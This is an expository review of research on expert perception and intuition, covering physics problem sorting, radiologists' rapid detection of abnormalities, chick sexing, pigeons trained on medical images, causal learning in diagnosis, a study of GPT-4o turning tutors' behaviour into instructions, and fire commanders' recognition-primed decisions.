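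Chi and colleagues also gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems with an inclined plane. One novice knew a lot about inclined planes, including the angle of the slope, the mass of the block and the coefficients of friction, but mentioned a physical law only at the end. One expert began with the laws and the conditions for using each. Much of what the experts said fits an if-then form, such as "if the plane is smooth, use conservation of mechanical energy". Some of the novice's rules had an "if" but no "then". The experts' rules resemble the productions in Chase and Simon's account of chess, except that the physicists stated theirs aloud.

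The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff uses the pulley problems to distinguish intuition from perception. According to *Forming Impressions*, an expert can talk a novice into an expert-like intuition but not into an expert-like perception. If a birdwatcher points out the black head and white eye ring, the novice will agree that the bird is an American robin, but it still won't look like one to the novice. If a physicist explains the two pulley problems, they may then really seem different to the novice. The test is useful but hard to apply, because a novice who says the problems now seem different may only have accepted the physicist's word for it, as with the robin.

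Quick recognition still plays a part in physics. One of the physicists named a possible principle after reading, on average, only a fifth of a problem. "A block is dropped from a height" was enough to suggest energy, and the physicist used the rest of the text to confirm or reject the idea. This checking may explain why the doctoral students took 45 seconds per problem in the first sorting experiment and the undergraduates took 30, when recognition alone should have made the doctoral students faster.

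*Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2016) found that some physics professors assigned problems to the wrong principle, then corrected themselves when asked to reconsider or to outline a solution. They knew the right principle, but a familiar cue had brought the wrong one to mind. This is the kind of error to expect from someone who recognises a pattern first and reasons afterwards.

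### What happened when others repeated the experiment

The 1981 result is one of the best known in research on expertise, but it has been hard to reproduce. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, report that most attempts to repeat it fail, according to an informal survey of physics education researchers, and that these failures are not published. Such a survey is weak evidence, but it comes from people who believe that the difference between experts and novices is real.

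Exact replication is impossible because most of the original problems are lost. Mason and Singh could identify only the seven that the 1981 paper mentions. They included these in one of two sets of 25 problems. About 400 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors sorted the problems. Mason and Singh counted a category as good only if it was based on a physical principle.

The students did better than the earlier study would suggest. None of the eight undergraduates in 1981 used Newton's second law or linear kinematics (motion in a straight line) as a category, while half made a category for ramps. Among the students who sorted the seven surviving problems, 18% used Newton's second law, 44% used linear kinematics, and only 19% made a category for ramps. These students were taking the less mathematical of the two courses, so they were not an especially strong group. Wolf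 and colleagues suggest that teachers may have changed what they emphasise because of the original finding.

The line between novice and expert also fell in a different place. Students in the more mathematical course put 34% of the newly written problems in good categories, and those in the other course put 19%. The stronger group's results overlapped considerably with those of the graduate students, whom Chi and colleagues had treated as experts. The gap between graduate students and professors was much larger.

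Interviews raised a further doubt about what sorting measures. One student had put a problem under "friction" because so many problems involve forces that "force" seemed too vague. Some students who chose such labels knew that Newton's second law would solve the problem. A student who labels a pile "friction" may therefore know the principle but think "friction" is a more helpful category.

#### The choice of problems

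The most serious criticism concerns the choice of problems. Wolf and colleagues describe an earlier study by Henry Veldhuis, who gave four sets of problems to 94 introductory students, five intermediate students and 20 professors. He could draw no conclusion from the set that imitated the original or from a similar set of ordinary textbook problems. The expected difference appeared only in the two sets he had built as grids, with each problem combining one surface feature and one principle. In those sets, the professors sorted by principle, while the novices sorted in a more complex way than by surface features alone.

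Some problems fit more than one category. The speed of the man on the rope, for example, also follows from the forces, because an acceleration of 2 m/s² over 4 metres gives the same 4 m/s. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some problems had two solutions, and they listed each under the principle that an assistant judged simpler or more elegant. Many of the physics professors Mason and Singh asked thought that any category leading to a correct solution should count as expert.

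Wolf and colleagues tried not to decide in advance what a good category is. They asked 18 professors and 23 novices to sort 50 problems, and measured the distance between any two people's sortings by counting the pairs of problems that only one of them had put together. If one person puts problems A, B and C in a pile and another puts only A and B together, they disagree about two pairs, A–C and B–C, so the distance is 2. The researchers then used a statistical analysis to find the main ways in which the 41 people differed. The largest difference was between "stackers", who made a few big piles, and "spreaders", who made many small ones, and it had nothing to do with expertise. The difference between professors and novices came second.

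*Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012), a companion study, found that researchers can tell experts from novices with a surprisingly small number of problems if they choose them carefully. This explains how the original experiment could succeed and many repetitions fail. It also narrows the conclusion to experts being able to look past the surface of a problem when it is misleading, since on an ordinary selection of problems they may not sort very differently from a good student. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that experts relied mainly on principles when judging whether two problems had similar solutions, but still did clearly worse when surface features were misleading.

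People's jobs also affect how they sort problems. Ormerod, Fritz and Ridgway (1999), in *From deep to superficial categorization with increasing expertise*, asked 20 mathematics teachers and 14 specialist writers of exam questions to sort 12 exam tasks in as many ways as they liked. Nearly all the teachers began with the mathematical content. Many of the writers began with the level of the exam, although all of them sorted by content at some point. The paper also cites a study of programming in which novices sorted problems by area of application and experts by type of algorithm. Managers who had been experienced programmers sorted them by the kind of programmer each would need, a category that looks superficial but reflects a decision managers have to make. A single sort shows which categories people find useful for the task, and they may have others.

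### What radiologists see in a fraction of a second

A physicist sorting problems can take 45 seconds over a card, which is long enough to reason about it. Researchers test what experts perceive before they have time to reason by showing radiologists an image for less than a second and then asking whether it was normal.

*Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes a classic experiment in which Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed X-rays to experienced radiologists for 200 milliseconds, too short a time for a deliberate search. The radiologists still noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities.

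Researchers usually report d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It is 0 for guessing and rises as someone gets better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. Kundel and Nodine's radiologists had a d′ of about 1. At that level, someone who is equally accurate on abnormal and normal images flags 69% of the abnormal ones and 31% of the normal ones.

In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Karla Evans and colleagues used mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with abnormalities that radiologists often miss even with unlimited time. Radiologists scored a d′ of about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and up to about 1 after two seconds, while novices did no better than chance. In another test, radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second and then clicked where the abnormality had been on a blank outline of the breast. They could tell that something was wrong, but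 their clicks were no more accurate than chance.

This is good evidence for the narrow claim that experts see differently. A radiologist applying a textbook rule, such as "a mass with a ragged edge is suspicious", would first have to find the mass and should then be able to point to it. Instead, the radiologists seem to have responded to the image as a whole, which researchers call its "gist".

The gist may not depend on a visible tumour. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms from women who were later found to have breast cancer. Other radiologists had judged these images normal when they were taken, and some contained no visible sign of cancer. The 23 radiologists could still tell them from healthy women's mammograms at better than chance. Radiologists can also do this with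 images of a woman's healthy breast when the cancer is in the other one.

One possible explanation is texture. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that measurements of an entire mammogram can predict how abnormal it will seem to radiologists at first glance. If a computer can measure the relevant features, someone may eventually describe them in words, as happened with the neonatal nurses' cues, although the radiologists did not learn them from such descriptions.

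*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* describes an experiment in which some viewers had half a second to look at each image and others had no time limit. Untrained viewers performed at chance even without a time limit. Radiologists picked up the gist in half a second, and it was not much stronger when they could study the image. The comparison shows that the skill takes training, but not which part of the training matters, because people with no medical background lack both the radiologists' factual knowledge and their experience of many thousands of images.

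#### The limits of a first impression

A d′ of 1 is far too low for diagnosis. At that level, a radiologist might flag 69% of women with cancer and 31% of those without it. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, the radiologist would flag about 310 of every 1,000, of whom three or four would have the disease.

Radiologists' first impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists saw the same mammograms on two occasions, for half a second each time. The researchers measured each radiologist's consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly. Only 13 of the 39 reached 0.6, the study's minimum for reliability, and none reached 0.75, its threshold for good reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was lower, at 0.31. The most accurate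 radiologists were also more consistent, so some people are probably better at this than others.

### From first impression to search

The holistic model, which Kundel and others developed, is the usual account of the glimpse's purpose. Experts form a quick impression of the whole image, which directs a slower inspection of the areas that look suspicious. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* reports that in one of Kundel's mammography studies, radiologists' eyes landed on two-thirds of the cancers within the first second. Less experienced readers have to look over most of the image before they find the problem.

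Experiments with everyday scenes show how a glimpse can help people search. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a method in which people see a scene briefly, are told what to find, and then search the scene through a small window that follows their gaze. The window hides everything else, so any benefit from seeing the whole scene must come from the preview. In familiar scenes, the preview guides where people look next because they have learned where things tend to be, much as radiologists have learned what healthy tissue tends to look like.

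The holistic model does not fit easily with the finding that radiologists could not locate what they had detected, because an impression without information about location cannot guide the eyes. The two results may concern different abnormalities, since Evans and colleagues deliberately chose subtle ones. Or the gist may only prompt a radiologist to search harder, and peripheral vision may find the more obvious cancers in the half second that follows. Either way, most of the diagnostic work comes after the first impression, and much of it draws on knowledge of anatomy and disease.

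### The gorilla in the lung scan

Radiologists also learn what to ignore. According to the information-reduction hypothesis, which *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents* discusses alongside the holistic model, experts deliberately skip what is irrelevant to the task. A radiologist looking for lung disease in a chest scan pays little attention to the liver or healthy lung tissue. This saves time, but it could also lead experts to miss things they did not expect.

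In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

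The experiment also included untrained observers, and none of them saw the gorilla either. Training had not made the radiologists worse at noticing it, though people often tell this story as a warning about the downsides of expertise. The likelier cause is the search itself, because anyone looking hard for one thing can overlook another. The study does show that perceptual expertise is narrow. The radiologists were far better than the untrained observers at finding nodules, but this skill gave them little protection against missing something large and strange in the same image.

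A study can show that expertise itself hurts performance only if novices beat experts. Ormerod and colleagues mention a study in which Beth Adelson showed programmers a flowchart that described a program in abstract terms, then asked a concrete question about its code. The novices answered better than the experts. Ormerod and colleagues suspect that such tests are artificial, because they ask experts to do a job that suits beginners. The chess players who missed a short solution because they saw a familiar longer one are a more natural example, since strong players train to find the best move.

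### Doctors who reason alike

Reading an image is only one part of diagnosis. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka studied the rest in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) by watching doctors work through simulated cases, some with actors as patients. They found no reliable difference in reasoning between doctors whom colleagues regarded as outstanding diagnosticians and other doctors, though they had expected one. Doctors in both groups thought of a few possible diagnoses early on and then looked for evidence to decide between them.

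Doctors who did well on one case often did poorly on the next, which researchers call content specificity. This suggests that good diagnosis depends less on a general method of reasoning than on what a doctor knows about the particular illness. De Groot had drawn a similar conclusion about chess grandmasters.

Scores on a handful of cases are noisy, so some of the variation was probably due to chance. The finding also doesn't show what the knowledge consists of. A doctor may do well on a case of heart failure because she understands how the heart works, or because she has seen dozens of similar patients.

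The brief-viewing studies support one of the pattern view's three claims, the one about perception, and the gorilla study shows how narrow that perception can be. The physics experiments and the work on clinical reasoning are evidence about mental models, although in clinical reasoning the models may be mixed with remembered cases. None of this research tests whether experts' confidence is well calibrated, but anyone who rates the same mammogram very differently on two occasions has good reason not to be very sure of either rating.

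## Training experiments: can expert perception be taught in words?

Unlike comparisons of radiologists with untrained people, training experiments can separate the effects of explanations from those of examples. They can also test two philosophers' claims about expert perception. Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts perceive without using concepts, which would leave a teacher with little to explain. Elijah Chudnoff thinks that an explanation can give a beginner an expert's intuitions but not an expert's perceptions.

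### Dreyfus and his critics

Dreyfus thought that beginners follow rules and experts do not. According to *Against a “Mindless” Account of Perceptual Expertise*, which criticises this view, a Dreyfusian expert sees that the present situation resembles earlier ones and responds directly to the resemblance. The resemblance is holistic, meaning that it belongs to the whole situation and can't be broken down into a list of features. Dreyfus therefore rejected chunks of the kind Chase and Simon proposed, because a chunk is only part of a situation and comes with an if-then rule. He wrote that the expert's perceptual skill "requires no conceptual repertoire at all".

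Dreyfus used a simple type of neural network, in which signals travel only forwards, to show how this could work. The first layer detects simple features, each later layer detects combinations of what the previous layer found, and the last layer produces a response. Correct responses strengthen the connections that led to them, so after enough practice the network responds well to new situations without storing any rule or any memory of a particular case. It may rely on features that nobody has a word for, and Dreyfus thought the same might be true of human experts.

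He also argued that experts do not notice themselves retrieving memories, and that they act too quickly to be doing so. Neither argument is strong. People are unaware of much of what their minds do, and in chunking theory a player can pick out one pattern among tens of thousands in a fraction of a second. A skill can also feel holistic while depending on separate parts, as reading seems to. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, points out that most people think they recognise whole words at a glance. But when Guy Van Orden asked people whether a word they saw was a flower, they often said yes to "rows", which suggests that they had converted the letters into sounds.

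The evidence that experts see objects as wholes is mixed. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise, and a common explanation is that people can no longer take it in as a whole. Tanaka and Philibert report in *The Expertise of Perception* that Diamond and Carey found a similar effect in dog-show judges, but only for the breeds they specialised in. When Robbins and McKone tested Labrador experts, turning the dogs upside down lowered their accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for faces. That test may have been unfair, because the experts specialised in British Labradors and more than half of the pictures showed American ones.

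Critics have better evidence against the claim that expert perception involves no concepts. A radiologist who knows that a patient is a gymnast or a hurdler is more likely to find a subtle pelvic fracture, because such fractures are common in these athletes. A radiologist may also need to know the patient's history, or whether the X-ray was underexposed, to tell whether a white spot is a tumour, a bone or a flaw in the image.

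Brain studies suggest that knowledge and goals affect vision itself. Assaf Harel and colleagues showed people the same picture, such as one of a cow, and asked either whether its subject was natural or man-made or which way the picture was tilted. The question changed the pattern of activity in a high-level visual area. According to Moshe Bar and colleagues, a blurry version of an image reaches the front of the brain after about 130 milliseconds. Predictions about what the object might be then travel back to the visual areas, about 50 milliseconds before the fine detail arrives there. None of this could happen in a network whose signals travel only forwards.

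Dreyfus could reply that an expert's background knowledge is itself a practical skill rather than a set of concepts. It is hard to see what evidence could count against this reply, since it lets him reclassify any knowledge that experts use quickly as practical skill. But researchers can still test a consequence of his view. If experts respond to features that nobody can describe, a description should not bring a beginner anywhere near their level.

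### Chudnoff on what experts can talk novices into

Chudnoff gives words a larger role than Dreyfus does. An explanation can change how the two pulley problems seem to a beginner, but not how a robin looks. In *Forming Impressions*, Chudnoff explains this difference by arguing that perceptual experiences and intuitions have different sources. Perceptual experiences come entirely from modules, specialised systems that process input from the senses. Training can change a module or create a new one over time, but telling someone a fact cannot, just as knowing that a stick in water is straight does not stop it from looking bent. Intuitions come from general-purpose thinking, in which a person represents a problem and then searches for an answer. An expert can walk a beginner through that process, so the beginner can reach the same intuition.

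The half of the claim that concerns intuition depends partly on how intuition is defined. *In Search of Intuition* (Chudnoff, 2019) counts "expertly guided intuitions", which a beginner has only with an expert's help, as real intuitions. Many psychologists would not, because the beginner reaches them by deliberate reasoning. Chudnoff acknowledges that the argument fails if intuitions have to be fast and automatic, and defines them instead by what it is like to have them.

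The half about perception is bolder because it relies on the idea that modules produce perceptual experience without help from the rest of the mind. The findings of Harel and Bar make that idea less certain. But even if a person's goals can affect vision, a short explanation might not be able to make a robin look different.

### One minute of instruction in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as early as possible, to avoid feeding birds that will never lay. Visible differences such as the comb appear only about a month after hatching. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers discovered how to tell the sexes apart on the first day, by gently opening the chick's vent and looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professional sexers look at each chick for about half a second. Many say they often don't know how they decide. Horsey quotes one who said of a difficult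 chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between the males and females in a published set of 18 labelled pictures. He then met Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe asking Carlson to circle the important part of each picture. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or curved inwards in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him sketches of the two shapes. As with the neonatal nurses, an outsider had to question the expert to turn the skill into a rule.

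Biederman and Shiffrar then showed the 18 pictures to 36 students and academic staff with no experience of chick sexing. They told everyone that half the chicks were male, and gave no feedback on the answers. Half the participants then spent about a minute reading instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A male's bead would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would look flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then judged the pictures again in a different order.

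| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | Not tested |

The two groups of novices came from different universities, but they started at nearly the same level, so the difference in university is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The novices who read the sheet also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between how well novices and professionals did on each picture rose from .21 before the instruction to .82 after it. This is good evidence that the professionals were also relying on the shape of the bead, whether or not they knew it.

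The result is a serious problem for Dreyfus, because a single page of text captured much of what the experts could do with these pictures. But the instruction may have worked so well because people can easily tell a bulge from a hollow, from almost any angle, so the novices only needed to know where to look. Biederman and Shiffrar note that people are slow and inaccurate at judging differences of degree, such as how long or how curved something is. A written guide, including a list of signs that an AI wrote a text, would probably help much less with a skill that depended on those judgments.

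#### What the pictures leave out

The study does not show that a novice can replace a professional after one minute of instruction, because T. H. Canfield had published the pictures in 1941 to illustrate rare and difficult types. The professionals never misjudged the most common types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how often each type occurs, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' score to 89.8%.

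That is still far below the professionals' accuracy of over 98% with live chicks. A sexer can press on a live chick's bead and watch how it moves. In a photograph, even the bead's shape can be misleading. All five professionals got one female wrong because the camera angle made its bead seem to bulge.

A few percentage points of accuracy made a large difference to a chick sexer's pay. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 99.4% accuracy, the average of the sexers' best levels, someone who sexed 1,000 chicks earned $9.94 and lost $2.10, for a total of $7.84. At 95%, the same person would have earned $9.50 and lost $17.50, for a net loss of $8.00. Anyone below about 97.2% would have lost money.

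The sexers estimated they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, while sexing about a million chicks a year. Several said they had spent the later years learning all the different "types". None remembered seeing a diagram like the one on the instruction sheet, since they had trained on live chicks that experts then checked. Biederman and Shiffrar think simple instructions could greatly speed up this learning, though they did not test this in a hatchery. A reasonable interpretation is that the rule works for ordinary chicks but sexers still need experience to recognize the unusual ones.

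#### How Chudnoff could reply

Chudnoff could accept all of these numbers. Like the beginner looking at the robin, the instructed novices may have found the lobes, checked the shape of the bead and concluded that the chick was male without the picture looking any different to them. The experiment measured the accuracy of their answers but did not test whether they could answer at a glance.

Horsey makes a similar point about two almost identical birds, the marsh tit and the willow tit. Someone who learns that only the willow tit has a distinct wing patch can tell them apart, but still has to think about the patch, so learning the cue does not by itself make recognition automatic.

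This defence is fair, but it makes Chudnoff's claim less important in practice. If beginners can reach an expert's verdicts without sharing the expert's perceptions, then lacking those perceptions matters only when they have to work quickly or when the rule doesn't cover the case. A better test would be to show instructed novices the pictures for only half a second, or to give them another task at the same time. If they still did well, Chudnoff's reply would be much harder to defend.

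### Pigeons that learned from examples alone

Experiments with animals can test the opposite case, in which a learner receives many examples and no explanation. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, trained pigeons to classify medical images. A pigeon pecked at an image on a touchscreen and then chose between a blue and a yellow button. It received food for a correct choice, and after a wrong one the same image came back until the pigeon chose correctly.

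The first task was to tell benign from malignant breast tissue in microscope images. The pigeons' accuracy rose from 50%, which is what guessing would give, to about 85% in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in images that the birds had never seen, and gave food for either answer to those images so that the birds could not learn from the test itself. They used the same method for two mammogram tasks: spotting tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer, and telling benign from malignant masses. These were the results on the first day with new images:

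| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant tissue | 87% | 85% |
| Calcium deposits or none | 83% | 69% |
| Benign or malignant masses | 71% | 50% |

The tissue result shows that a learner with no medical knowledge can acquire part of a pathologist's visual skill from examples and feedback. It is the best support for Dreyfus in these experiments, because pigeons can't follow a textbook. But the task was much easier than a pathologist's job. A pathologist had used medical knowledge to choose fairly clear cases, isolate the relevant areas and supply the correct answers, so the birds didn't need that knowledge themselves.

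With the masses, the birds had only memorised the pictures. After 80 days of training, two birds scored around 80% on the familiar images and the other two around 60%, but the four averaged just 44% on new images over the next four days of testing. A high score on familiar cases therefore does not prove skill. Telling these masses apart is difficult even for radiologists, and each bird trained on just 20 of them, in different orientations, so the experiment does not show whether a few hundred would have been enough.

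Learners who are taught by example also have to find their own cues, and they may pick the wrong ones. The malignant tissue samples tended to be darker and higher in contrast than the benign ones. When the researchers trained other pigeons on images with the colour removed and the brightness evened out, they still did better than chance on new images, but clearly worse than the birds trained in full colour. Some of the full-colour group's success had probably depended on colour or brightness. A teacher could tell a medical student in one sentence not to rely on how dark a slide looks.

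Pooling the birds' answers gave better results. Levenson and colleagues scored each image by how many of four birds had called it malignant, then measured how often a malignant image would score higher than a benign one, counting ties as half. The result was 0.99, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the individual birds. This suggests the birds made different mistakes. But the four had already trained on all of these images, so the result is weak evidence of how a group would do on new ones.

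### Learning birds by name

People can also learn from examples without being told what to look for. In *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005) asked whether seeing many examples is enough, or whether it matters what people do with them. They trained students on pictures of ten owl species and ten wading bird species. Half of the students learned to name the species of each owl but called every wading bird a "wading bird". The other half did the reverse. Everyone saw the two families equally often.

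Before and after about a week of training, the students saw pairs of pictures for 150 milliseconds each and said whether the two birds belonged to the same species. The table gives their d′ scores after training, averaged over owls and wading birds. Before training, the scores were about 1.8. As in the mammogram studies, a score of 0 means guessing.

| Pictures in the final test | Learned by species | Learned by family | Difference |
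|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the training | 4.13 | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| New pictures of the same species | 2.59 | 1.85 | 0.74 |
| Species they had never seen | 2.07 | 1.77 | 0.30 |

The students gained little from merely looking at birds and much more from having to tell the species apart. Some of the benefit carried over to new pictures and even to new species, but it shrank quickly as the birds became less familiar, and for new species of owl the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Much of the improvement was evidently tied to the particular pictures used in training, although none of it was as narrow as the pigeons' memory for masses. Seven of the original 28 students dropped out because they could not learn six species on the first day, so the results apply to people who are reasonably good at telling species apart.

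These students had learned from words only in a limited sense. From a name like "elf owl" they learned that this bird differed from a barn owl, but not how, and they had to find the difference themselves. Tanaka and Philibert describe such names as "hooks" that lead people to look at finer details. The names may not be essential, because anyone who has to tell two owls apart and learns of each mistake has a reason to look closely. Tanaka and Philibert mention an example of people learning distinctions at this level without labels.

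The brief viewing times make this better evidence of a change in perception than the chick experiment, since students had little time to apply a rule. It fits Chudnoff's view that perception changes through training, though the change here took days rather than years. However, the students had learned only part of what a birdwatcher knows. Tanaka and Philibert point out that an experienced birder in a forest expects to see flycatchers and nuthatches, which narrows the possibilities before a bird comes into view.

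### Learning why symptoms go together

Diagnosis from a written description requires no special eyesight, so it is a good way to test what organised knowledge adds. Doctors may rely on basic science without mentioning it, so earlier studies in which they seldom mentioned it while thinking aloud are weak evidence that they make little use of it in routine diagnosis. Nicole Woods and colleagues tested the value of this knowledge directly by teaching some beginners the causes of symptoms and others only the symptoms.

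In the first experiment in *The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis* (Woods, Brooks and Norman, 2005), 36 undergraduates learned about four types of nerve and muscle disorder. One group learned how each disorder produces its symptoms, and the other learned how likely each symptom is in each disorder. The groups did equally well on test cases straight afterwards. A week later, the students who had learned the mechanisms still got 52% right, while the others had fallen to 43%.

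These students knew little about medicine, and probabilities are hard to remember. Woods, Neville and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Basic Science in Clinical Diagnosis*, therefore repeated the experiment with 58 medical students and a fairer comparison. Both groups read the same list of symptoms for four real diseases. One group's text also explained what caused the symptoms. A stroke, for example, can produce exaggerated reflexes because it interrupts the nerve pathways that normally keep reflexes in check. The other group's text instead included facts of similar length that didn't help with diagnosis, such as how common the disease was.

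After 15 to 20 minutes of study, both groups diagnosed about 70% of the cases correctly. A week later, without further study, the students who had learned the causes diagnosed 62% of a new set correctly and the others 51%. The two groups remembered the individual symptoms about equally well (77% and 76% on a memory test), so the difference did not simply come from better memory for the list. Woods and colleagues suggest that learning the causes helped students see which symptoms belonged together, so that they gave more weight to those that fitted the disease.

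Woods, Brooks and Norman (2007), in *It all make sense*, found a similar difference with invented diseases, so earlier knowledge of the diseases can't explain it. A week after training, the students who had learned the causes got 89% of cases right, and the others got 78%. A second experiment found that students relied more on causal information after a delay than they had at first.

These experiments support the main rival to the pattern view. Both groups learned facts from a text, and the group whose facts were linked by causes kept more of its skill. The results aren't direct evidence against pattern recognition, because nobody in the experiments learned from many cases. They also don't show that experienced doctors reason from causes. Woods and colleagues note that experts rely heavily on their memories of earlier patients and turn to basic science mainly in very difficult cases. Causal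 knowledge may matter most early on, when a student has few patients to remember.

### When a language model explains the experts

Two psychologists found the chick-sexing rule by spending time with an expert and spotting the difference themselves. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether an AI system could do similar work by studying what experts do rather than asking them to explain it.

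They used real online conversations between mathematics tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with the child's mistake, such as saying that 6 times 9 plus 2 is 99. An earlier research team had collected the novice tutors' original replies and asked expert teachers what they would have said instead. The team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework for responding to mistakes.

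Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations, with both sets of replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It listed eight steps, the second of which was to acknowledge the student's effort. They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and gave each person this list, the experts' own framework, one of two other lists from the model, or no guidance. In total, 456 people each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was.

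Without guidance, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts'. With the experts' framework they scored 0.43 points below, and with the model's eight steps they scored 0.09 points above, a difference too small to mean anything. Cho and colleagues see this as support for the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", because the experts did something that their own account left out.

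Most of what it had left out seems to have been encouragement. The novices who used the eight steps wrote much more caring replies than those who used the framework, but not significantly more useful ones. About 60% of the replies written with the steps began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' framework did include encouragement, but as one of ten possible strategies, where a novice could easily miss it, while the model had made it a step that anyone could carry out.

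The form of the advice mattered. When the researchers made GPT-4o fit its advice into three steps, the advice worked no better than the experts' framework, even though the model had processed the same conversations. So at least part of the advantage came from giving novices a concrete list to follow, rather than from discovering knowledge the experts could not express.

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Here the experts' conversations did seem to help, since advice based on them led to more useful replies than two sets of general teaching tips from university websites. But the general tips did as well or better on caring, and the overall scores did not differ significantly. The benefit also depended on which model produced the advice. Advice from Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, worked less well than the experts' framework.

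The scoring is the main reason for caution. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings correlated .71 with GPT-4o's overall but only .54 for usefulness. GPT-4o's own replies without any guidance scored almost as high as the experts', although in the example about 6 times 9 it just gave the child the answer. A scale that barely separates such replies from the experts' is a poor measure of expert teaching. The study also did not measure whether any child learned more. It shows that a model can turn examples of expert behaviour into instructions that novices can follow at once, although it mostly taught these novices a tone of voice.

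## Field studies and track records: when expert intuition deserves trust

The people who learned to sex chicks or name owls were given tasks chosen by researchers, with known answers, but professionals often have to act before anyone knows the answer. Two groups of psychologists have studied how well professionals do this and formed opposite impressions. One group interviewed firefighters and nurses about difficult cases and admired their skill. The other compared predictions by psychologists and political experts with what later happened, and found that a simple formula or an ordinary newspaper reader often did at least as well.

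### How fire commanders choose what to do

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire commanders who averaged 23 years' experience. Each commander recounted a challenging incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went through it again and marked every point at which the commander could have done something else. If a commander could not name an alternative, they asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested something themselves. The researchers had expected commanders under pressure to compare just two options instead of many, but the commanders usually said they had thought of only one.

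The interviews produced 32 accounts containing 156 decisions. Three accounts were about one enormous fire at an oil pumping station, which the table shows separately.

| How the commander reached the decision | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **22** | **134** |

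Commanders rarely recognised a situation because it resembled one particular past event. In one of the three cases where they did, a commander saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen during a fire, and moved the crowd back. In the other cases, commanders seemed to have merged hundreds of past fires into a general sense of what a house fire or a factory fire is like, which Klein and colleagues call a prototype.

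At the pumping station, a huge oil tank ruptured in midwinter and caught fire. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it, so they had no prototype to use. They argued over what to do, took the third day off just to plan, and needed a week and outside consultants to contain the blaze. Recognition accounted for 45% of the decisions there and 87% elsewhere. The lack of a prototype probably explains only part of that gap, since the chiefs also had more time and made many decisions as a group.

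### Recognition followed by mental simulation

From these accounts, Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

1. The commander sizes up the scene, taking in visible cues, likely causes and the most urgent goals, and recognises it as a typical case of some kind.
2. This recognition brings to mind what should happen next and an action that usually works, sometimes with others in reserve.
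3. If there is time and any doubt about the action, the commander imagines carrying it out in this particular place and looks for anything that could go wrong.
4. If the action seems workable, the commander orders it. If not, the commander either adjusts it or rejects it and considers the next one.

The commander takes the first option that seems good enough, without having to compare it with others. If events don't match expectations, the commander has to reassess the scene.

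One rescue shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign below a highway overpass, and two firefighters were holding her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. But the woman was face down, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for the same reason. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It had only one buckle and could go on from behind, so he sent for it. All this took less than a minute.

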